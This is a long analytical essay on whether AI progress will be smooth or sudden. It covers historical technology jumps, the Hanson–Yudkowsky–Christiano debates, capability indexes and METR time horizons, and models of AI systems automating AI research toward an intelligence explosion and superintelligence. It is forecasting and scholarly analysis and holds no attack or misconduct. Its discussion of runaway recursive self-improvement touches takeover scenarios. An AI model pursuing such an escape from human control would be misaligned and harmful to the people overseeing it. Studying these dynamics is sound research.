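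The choice of trend curve can matter as much as the choice of cases. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the exponential or linear trend in ship size, which Grace estimated from British warships. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and all the jumps in warship size disappear. The hyperbola reaches infinity in the late 1860s, however, while by many measures it took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

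Because AI Impacts measured jumps only against lines and exponentials, its count is a poor argument against a smooth but accelerating path.

### Where the jumps occurred

Christiano's view implies that jumps should be rare in whatever people are paying for and more common in things they care less about. Grace did not test this directly and lists it among her open questions, but some of her figures suggest it is right. The 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and uncertain ones, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Three trends measured value net of costs, and none of them jumped, although their data were especially poor.

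Several of the ten large jumps were also not very useful. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun, meant to frighten Parisians, could hit nothing smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than ordinary explosives of the same weight, but at first they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause the same destruction. Christiano guessed that they became significantly better value only after a few more years and tens of billions of dollars.

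In a later article, AI Impacts suggests that the first version of a major technology is almost always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic cable took all day to send a few sentences and failed within weeks. The first penicillin apparatus could not purify enough of the drug to save its first patient. Nuclear weapons were again an exception, because the Manhattan Project had to turn very scarce material into a usable weapon quickly and in secret.

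This pattern partly supports Christiano's view, since weak versions do come first. But a cable that barely works does not earn much money or change the economy, and AI Impacts adds that good versions often follow quickly. AI Impacts also estimates about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the article's four proposed patterns is mostly wrong.

Some of the jumps came from gradual progress that the chosen measure did not capture. The Wright brothers' airplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-setting liner a few years later. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been at most six years ahead of the trend. Airplanes got faster for another 16 years before one could cross nonstop, so the record showed all those years of progress at once. Missiles are an even clearer case, because an unpowered missile has to travel at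 thousands of miles an hour to cross the ocean. The first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by an enormous margin, and anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

### Many small innovations or a few large ones

Hanson asks how lumpy innovation is, meaning how much progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. A team that finds a very large innovation might jump far ahead of everyone else, and he sees this as the main reason to expect a local takeoff. But according to a large literature on innovation, most of the value usually comes from many small improvements, and he thinks the same has been true of computer science.

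In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky took it as strong evidence against Hanson's view because the program discarded everything people had learned about Go over the centuries, surpassed the versions that had used human games, and did so very quickly without redesigning itself. Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often such advances happen, just as one large earthquake should not change estimates of their frequency, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind before the world ended.

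In response, Hanson proposed a test using existing citation data. Important papers attract more citations, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have unusually unequal citations. Researchers had found that the distribution of citations was nearly the same in most fields after they divided each paper's count by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected machine learning to fit this pattern, but he did not have its figures.

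He acknowledged that citations are an indirect measure. They might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case every field would look alike however lumpy its progress was. Readers of his blog added that companies and armies may keep their most important results secret, and that AI progress might become lumpy only after AI can improve itself.

Even if the test came out as Hanson expected, with AI research no lumpier than other research, that would not rule out large lumps. The common citation curve is roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the number of citations follows a bell curve. Such a distribution has a heavy tail and can be very lumpy. If the value of innovations were lognormal and its logarithm had a standard deviation of 1, the best 1 percent of innovations would provide 9 percent of the total value. With a standard deviation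 of 2 they would provide 37 percent, and with 3 they would provide 75 percent. If AI research did have large lumps, the result would only mean that other fields have them too, as search models of ideas with thick tails would predict.

In the 2021 debate, Christiano estimated how far the jump in Go was ahead of the earlier trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it represented 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for faster hardware and for the way testing a program against earlier versions of itself inflates its rating, his best guess was that it was about ten years ahead of the trend, the smallest departure that AI Impacts counts as a jump. He admitted that this was much more than he had first thought.

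The AI Impacts figures fit Hanson's general view fairly well. Even in the trends that had at least one large jump, smaller advances provided 62 percent of the progress. But the other 38 percent came from rare jumps, so progress in these trends was not smooth, and a forecaster who ignored the jumps would sometimes be wrong by a century.

### When the last part arrives

A series of small advances can also have a sudden effect. The atomic bomb required many separate advances, and the largest nuclear explosion anyone could produce stayed at zero until all of them were in place, when it jumped to about 22 kilotons. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a similar description of general intelligence as "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". A count of innovations by size, such as Hanson's, would not detect such a jump, because the last advance may be no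 larger than the others.

Yudkowsky's preferred comparison is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to k new neutrons on average. A small change in k can determine whether the reaction dies out. If k is 0.999, one neutron produces a total of about 1,000 before the reaction stops. If k is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows exponentially on average.

But just above the threshold, the number of neutrons grows by only 0.1 percent per generation. How explosive the reaction becomes depends on how far k rises above 1 and how long a generation takes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined the 2021 debate, described the disagreement about AI in similar terms. She said a weak AI improving itself without human help would take infinitely long to reach overwhelming power, but at some point the time needed would become finite. As she understood them, Yudkowsky expected it to drop straight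 to something short, while Christiano expected it to start out very long and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement, and guessed that the time would halve about every year.

Late payoffs also affect how much a lead matters. In the earlier example of two equally able teams racing to make 100 small discoveries, the winner led by about 11 months on average. If the discoveries are useless until the last one is made, the lead is the same length, but during it the winner has the full benefit of the discoveries and the other team has none. The lead would be shorter if the teams had published most of their discoveries. Rivals might still have little warning, because a project that was 99 percent finished would have nothing impressive to show.

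### From single products to the whole economy

None of the ten large jumps visibly changed the growth rate of the world economy. For example, the record height for a structure rose from 5 to 13 meters over seven thousand years, and then the Egyptians built five record-setting pyramids within about a century. The last was 146.5 meters tall, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Farming and industry did change the growth rate of the world economy, but farming spread over millennia and industry over centuries. Sudden jumps in a product and new growth modes can therefore occur without each other.

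One reason is that jumps in different products average out. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1 percent a year, an economy of a thousand equally important technologies would have about one large jump a year, and each jump would directly affect a thousandth of output. Yudkowsky himself calls world output one of the smoothest measures, because it adds up so many things and has so many bottlenecks. But he expects AI to go around the existing economy instead of slowly speeding it up.

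A new growth mode is more like a change in how fast a technology improves than like a single jump. Grace found at least one sharp change of this kind in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those it coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. AI Impacts gives doubling times for a few cases, from which one can calculate step heights.

| Change in technology | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Step height |
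|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic crossing speed, sail to steam | 300 years | 50 years | 6 |
| Atlantic crossing speed, steam to aircraft | 50 years | Under 20 years | Over 2.5 |
| Telecommunications, with fiber optics | 6 years | 2 years | 3 |
| Brightest artificial light, with lasers | 10 years | 6 months | 20 |

These steps are mostly smaller than those in world output, which grew at least 57 times as fast under industry as under farming. But AI Impacts chose these examples to illustrate acceleration, and computer hardware kept improving smoothly through several changes in the underlying technology. The size of a step also depends on the dates compared. Grace reports that the intensity of light grew by half a percent a year before the 1940s and by 90 percent a year for the next 65 years, a step of about 130.

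The step widths carry over even less well. Sailing ships doubled their speed only about once before steamships overtook them, and steamships doubled theirs about twice before aircraft overtook them. Airplanes came from a separate line of engineering, based on engines and wings, so their arrival did not depend on ships reaching a certain speed, whereas a new growth mode might depend on the economy reaching a certain size.

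Under the earlier model of investment returns, a technology can speed up the whole economy only if it improves even the marginal project. Telegraphs and superconductors fell far short of that, but AI that could do almost all human work would meet the condition. The history of single products would then be a reasonable guide to how suddenly that ability might appear, but a much worse guide to how quickly growth would follow, because companies would still have to build the power stations, factories and robots needed to use it.

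## Whether measured AI capability has risen smoothly or in steps

AI Impacts could count how many years ahead of trend a record for ships or bridges came because these have natural units of measurement. Machine intelligence has no natural unit, so researchers use test scores, errors in predicting text, or the length of the jobs a system can finish. The same stretch of progress can look smooth on one of these measures and abrupt on another.

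A step in capability could be a jump, where one system scores far above the earlier trend and progress then continues at its old pace. It could also be a change of slope, where no single system stands out but scores rise faster from then on. A change of slope more closely resembles a new growth mode, while a jump matters more for whether one developer suddenly gets ahead.

### Emergent abilities

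Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train them. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) found that performance on individual tasks often did not improve so smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 across a wide range of sizes scored close to zero, but accuracy rose sharply once training used about 2 × 10^22 calculations.

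Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had caused most of these jumps. A model that gets three digits of a four-digit answer right scores zero if only exact answers count. When they gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually with size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

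For example, suppose a system must get all 100 steps of a job right, and its error rate per step halves each year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Success on the 100-step job | Longest job it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 2 | 4% | 1.7% | 17 steps |
| 3 | 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 4 | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 5 | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 6 | 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps |

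Testing only the whole job shows almost no progress for two years and then a rise from 2 to 61 percent in three years. The last column shows the same progress as a steady doubling. But the sudden rise is partly real, because an employer has little use for a program that gets 96 of 100 steps right and ruins the job with the other four.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested this kind of compounding by giving models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so they only had to carry out simple steps. Larger models carried out many more steps correctly, even where small ones were nearly perfect on a single step. The error rate also rose as the job went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in their context. Models that reasoned before answering were much less prone to this. An improvement that removes such an effect could raise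 success on long jobs faster than the table suggests.

Some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even when scored with partial credit. Chance can also create a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, each copy tended either to learn the skill or to fail, and the odds of learning it changed gradually with size. A company that can afford to train only one very large model would see only whether that model succeeded, so a gradual change in the odds could look like a jump.

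### One score from many tests

The research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. The units are arbitrary. On Epoch AI's original scale, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year. The current scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

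Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The rate for models that do not reason at length before answering is 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, its o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025.

A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174, which Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, lists as the current frontier. Growth of 14 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro's score would have brought the record to only 168, so the new model was about six points, or five months, ahead of that trend.

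AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, and Fable 5.2 falls far short of that. But a ten-year jump on this index would be 140 points, far more than the whole rise since GPT-4. In a field that moves this quickly, a jump worth only months of progress could still matter to competitors.

The index may also hide jumps in individual abilities. It averages over many abilities, much as world output averages over many products, so a jump in one hardly moves it.

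### How long a job AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit with a more obvious meaning. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, then fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. It measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the AI runs.

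The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, with a shrinking doubling time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the part of 2025 he had seen. He had thought there were good arguments that the horizon would grow much faster that year, reaching eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding their training runs and their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Progress sped up somewhat, but he saw no very large jumps.

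METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

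At that rate, the horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year. If Epoch's index rises by 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to roughly four points. The same progress is therefore linear on the index and exponential in the time horizon. If the two measures kept moving together, Fable 5.2's six-point lead over the index's trend would correspond to a horizon about 2.7 times as long as the trend predicts.

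The estimates for long tasks are uncertain. In a January revision, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate, and the trend depended somewhat on which tasks were in the set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also reports that METR, on review, judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

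Very high reliability is even harder to measure. To estimate the length of tasks a model finishes 99 percent of the time, METR (2026) would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. Yet small error rates determine whether a system can do very long jobs.

Progress also looks different on work that a computer cannot check. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for its staff, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. A pass mark can hide improvement here too. Faisal says every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

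Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. Faisal gives his results for the horizon, the length of tasks that models finish 80 percent of the time. It is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implied. So the smooth exponential describes self-contained tasks with checkable answers, and it may overstate both how capable AI is at everyday research work and how fast it is improving.

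### A jump or a change of slope

Epoch AI has found one clear change of slope in its index, which it dates to April 2024. The best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Epoch AI also finds a smaller change in METR's time horizons, whose growth sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

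The results of these tests depend on the scale. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate always accelerates when measured in hours, because each doubling adds more hours than the last. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons when it compares several measures. This turns steady doubling into a straight line, so the trend accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks.

There may have been a second change of slope in late 2025, but the evidence differs between companies. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index, only a little above Epoch's 14. At Anthropic the change looks much larger. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to results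 from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Whether this was a change of slope or a jump depends partly on which models the graph includes. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from the public models alone for a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the same pace before and after, but that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. That slope lies inside METR's interval, so the data are compatible with either a change of slope alone or a change of slope plus a jump. Outsiders have little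 evidence for deciding between the two, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Prediction error as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits based partly on it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives values measured on the company's internal code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

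With natural logarithms, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next piece. That modest improvement accompanied the change from the first ChatGPT to AI that solves open problems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. He expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

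Anthropic's chief scientist replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls prediction error an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after its first stage of training, but it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning. He compared the error of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

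| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while prediction error barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

The two measures also changed differently over time. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the prediction error of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply. Epoch's index rose steadily through most of that flat period. Prediction error falls smoothly as training computation increases, but companies increase their computation and improve their methods unevenly. Pachocki attributes most of the steep fall in 2026 to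 long-term investments in research and computing.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that part of the plateau could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden a real improvement. thezvi doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable because each uses its own test text, an objection Microsoft's AI chief raises in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

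Some of any text is unpredictable, so the error has a minimum above zero, and no one knows what that minimum is either. The error above the minimum fell by a factor of 1.6 between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76 if the minimum is 0.40, and by a factor of 3.1 if the minimum is 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models get close to the minimum, so a flattening curve would not show that progress was slowing.

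机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model, completed in November but not released, shows both a large fall in prediction error and a marked jump in capability over Fable 5.2.

### A different kind of AI

All these trends describe language models. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that they are weak evidence about the systems that worry him most. He expects language models to fall short of superintelligence, and a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain to reach it. The brain shows that a fairly simple learning method is enough to invent science and technology without billions of pages of text to imitate, and he thinks a small group could find such a method.

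Byrnes expects very little warning. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. His reason is that language models get human abilities by imitation, so they are useful long before they can work things out for themselves. A system that does not imitate has to work everything out for itself from the start, and by the time it can do that well enough to matter, it is most of the way to doing it better than people.

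One reply is that reasoning models were a major change of method, and they more than doubled the slope of Epoch's index without producing a jump of several years' progress. Byrnes could answer that reasoning models are still language models. A better reply is that language models keep improving while researchers look for the alternative, so a method that would have been far ahead of everything in 2025 might be only slightly ahead of later models. Those models could also help many groups find the new method at about the same time. The mathematical results that Pachocki describes also make it harder to argue that language models only rearrange what people already know.

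The nearest precedent for Byrnes's claim that systems that don't imitate humans can pass the human level quickly is AlphaGo Zero. It learned Go without human games and was, by Christiano's estimate, about ten years ahead of the trend. This supports the claim, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could practice millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Research on medicines or factories gives slower and less certain feedback. The smooth record since 2023 is good evidence about the next few language models, but it is weak evidence against Byrnes because it includes no system of the kind he describes.

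### From test scores to growth modes

Even a smooth rise in capability would not settle how far apart growth modes lie, because a growth mode is a pace of output, and output need not follow test scores. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on Epoch's index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither they nor the four other models it tried on Epoch's own work met the standard for an employee.

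Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, AI does its share of them at no cost, and people move to the remaining tasks. Output is then 1/(1 − x) times its original level, where x is the share of tasks that AI does. If x rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, output first doubles in five years, then doubles again in two and a half, and again in one and a quarter. Output therefore grows hyperbolically with b = 1, which is a near-continuum of modes.

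If x instead stops at 90 percent because the last tasks are too hard, output levels off at ten times its old level and no lasting new growth mode begins. If companies can use AI only when it finishes whole jobs, and most jobs need about the same reliability, x could stay near zero for years and then rise almost to one, as success did on the 100-step job. The economy would then cross a wide gap between growth modes quickly. The same steady fall in errors could produce any of the three outcomes.

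Epoch's index rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, while the world economy stayed in its industrial mode. The curve therefore can't show how much further the index would have to rise before the economy left that mode, or how much faster the economy would grow in the next one.

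## Models of AI systems that improve AI research

So far, people have done most of the research that makes AI more capable. If AI takes over that research, each improvement could speed up the search for the next. Writers call this feedback recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, whether AI only helps human researchers or does all the work, and whether the feedback soon fizzles out or explodes.

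Models of AI systems that improve AI research have to make assumptions about the levels of ability between today's AI and superintelligence. Several of the models' best-known results depend on whether those levels are close together.

### Stall or explode

In his 2008 post *hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to investing in bonds. An investor who spends the interest earns the same amount every year, so total earnings y grow linearly, y = mt. An investor who reinvests the interest has dy/dt = my, so y grows exponentially.

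An AI that improved its own design would reinvest in this way, because it would also improve the designer. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that writes a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If its own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one and start its next project with a better memory.

He thought such a loop would either explode or quickly peter out because each improvement made too few others possible. Progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he called this narrow range a keyhole.

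One reader questioned how Yudkowsky could know the keyhole was small if, as he had also said, nobody could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically. Yudkowsky answered that estimating the size of a target is easier than predicting whether something will hit it. A century contains only about ten thousand times as many processor steps as a week, and he considered that difference a small part of the range of possible speeds.

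Another reader pointed out that m can take any value in the bond equation, and that no special value separates fast from slow. The first reader added that humans would do all the early work on AI, possibly for many years, so the process would start at a human pace. This is a good reply because the starting speed is not a random draw from everything physics allows, and a loop that starts slowly may take a long time to become fast.

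Hanson accepted that the mathematics could produce infinite growth, but said the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than the effects that dampen it. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. A good city depends on getting many details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the rest. He expected the same to be true of minds.

### Returns on cognitive investment

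In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the central question as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve its hardware or mental design. To make the dispute more precise, he proposed that each side write down its return curve so that others could check it against evidence such as the evolution of human brains or the progress of computer chess.

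The 2008 debate had lacked such curves, as neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had said how much extra ability a doubling of effort would bring. Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has many visible flaws, so an AI could go well beyond the human level just by correcting them. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

Growth economists have a standard equation for this. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given set of chips, and let R be research effort. Then

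growth rate of A = cR / A^(1/r),

where c is a constant. Dividing by A^(1/r) makes improvements harder to find as software gets better. The number r is how many times software quality eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to software quality. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), which is the equation for hyperbolic growth with b = 1 − 1/r. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

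| Returns to research (r) | Value of b | Second doubling | Time for ten doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 24 months | 1,023 years | Growth fades |
| 1 | 0 | 12 months | 10 years | Growth stays exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years | Growth accelerates slowly |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years | Growth accelerates quickly |

When r is 0.5, a doubling of software quality doubles research effort but makes improvements four times as hard to find, so the next doubling takes twice as long. When r is 1, the two effects cancel. When r is 2, improvements become only 1.4 times as hard to find, so if the first doubling took one year, an endless series of doublings would take 3.4 years.

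Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, which would be quite a coincidence, so Yudkowsky's keyhole is narrow in that sense. But when r is close to 1, growth speeds up or slows down very gradually. If r is between about 0.91 and 1.11, the doubling time changes by no more than a factor of two over ten doublings, which is a thousandfold improvement.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate of r for AI software, which has a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The keyhole from 0.91 to 1.11 covers about 9 percent of that range on a logarithmic scale, so Yudkowsky was right that most plausible values lie outside it. The central estimate is only just outside, however. Growth at 1.2 would hardly be an explosion, since a thousandfold improvement makes progress only about three times as fast.

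### The gap between partial and full automation

The equation does not include levels of ability. To forecast a takeoff, a model also needs to specify how much AI must improve before it can do the research.

Davidson did this in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computation used to train a model with the quality of its algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, with tasks weighted by economic value.

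Between those two points, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute rises. Some of these tasks are in AI research, so AI helps close the rest of the gap. Spending on chips and research also grows. In the median simulation, it takes three years to get from the first point to the second.

A 10,000-fold gap is about 13 doublings. Forethought puts the recent doubling time of effective training compute at about three months, so closing the gap would take about 40 months even if progress never sped up. Much of the three-year result therefore comes from the size of the gap and the ordinary pace of progress.

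The time needed to cross the gap also depends on how tasks are spread across it. Suppose AI research consists of the same mix of tasks, and its speed depends only on how much work is left for people. If the share of tasks that AI can do rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent over the 13 doublings, the crossing takes about 20 months instead of 40. If AI becomes able to do all the remaining tasks only at the end, the crossing takes the full 40 months, and research does not accelerate earlier in a way that could serve as a warning.

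*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, uses a series of milestones. Its forecast gives each milestone a research speed-up, which is how many times faster algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone. It also estimates how long humans would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI.

| Milestone | Research speed-up | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
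|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – |

The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence about a year later. That year contains 118 years of human research.

The milestones are more like points on a continuous rise in research speed than separate jumps. If the speed-up rises smoothly between milestones, getting from the first to the last takes about ten months. If the speed-up stays fixed until AI reaches the next milestone, it takes about 23 months. The gaps between milestones are the same in both cases, so assuming a smooth rise more than halves the time.

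In December 2025 the same team published a new model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original one had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The forecast date therefore depended heavily on how much AI helps with research before it can take over the coding.

### Software, chips and chip factories

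Besides better software, Forethought considers AI that designs better chips, and AI and robots that build more of them. It estimates how far each could improve AI before reaching physical limits.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12, or 40 doublings |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print chips | 65% | 10^6, or 20 doublings |
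| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5, or 17 doublings |

The figure for chip production assumes that all the energy comes from Earth. Capturing the sun's entire output would add another factor of 10^9. All the estimates are rough, and the probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The software loop will probably start first, because it has the shortest delays and AI companies can automate their own work most easily, but it has the weakest returns. Historically, each doubling of total research on computer hardware has led to about five doublings of the computation a dollar buys, though the figure would be lower if only the thinking work doubled. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. Forethought gives software and chip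 technology together a 75 percent chance of accelerating, and all three loops together a 90 percent chance.

Forty doublings of software could contain five growth modes of eight doublings each, or twenty modes of two doublings. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of three months, software would complete all forty in about 27 months. By then it would be doubling roughly once a day, about the fastest pace Forethought considers theoretically possible. But the three-month doubling time comes from a period when companies were also buying many more chips, so software alone would start more slowly. And a model's quality can't double every day if each new version takes three months to train, so most of the late gains would have to come from methods that avoid full retraining.

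Forethought also describes a bumpier path, in which a burst of software progress slows after about a thousandfold improvement, roughly equal to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Progress would then continue slowly until the feedback loops that involve chips started.

Davidson and Houlden, together with the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, extended this kind of analysis in 2026. They model innovation as a network in which progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others. Growth in the model is explosive if an initial improvement, after all its effects on other fields, leads to a larger further improvement. This happens exactly when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes the links is greater than 1.

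A network of just software and chips shows how this works. Suppose AI does a share f of the research in both fields, and a doubling of effective compute raises research effort by f doublings. That effort buys f × r₁ doublings of software and f × r₂ doublings of chip performance. Growth feeds on itself if

f × (r₁ + r₂) > 1.

With r₁ at 1.2 and no progress in chips, AI would have to do more than 83 percent of software research for progress to become explosive. If AI also does hardware research and r₂ is 5, the historical figure for hardware, 16 percent of the research in each field is enough. If r₂ is only 2, the threshold is 31 percent. Two feedback loops that would each fade alone at a given level of automation can therefore produce explosive progress together.

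Growth that passes these low thresholds may still accelerate only over decades, especially if every round has to wait for new chips. The formula assumes that AI's contribution can keep growing in value while people do the rest of the work. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, the remaining human tasks soon limit the pace of research, and automating less than 100 percent of the tasks is not enough.

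### Compute as a bottleneck

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments, which require chips. A reader of *hard takeoff* raised an early version of this objection in 2008, pointing out that an AI can think of many hypotheses but still has to test them, and that physicists need a Large Hadron Collider to test some of theirs.

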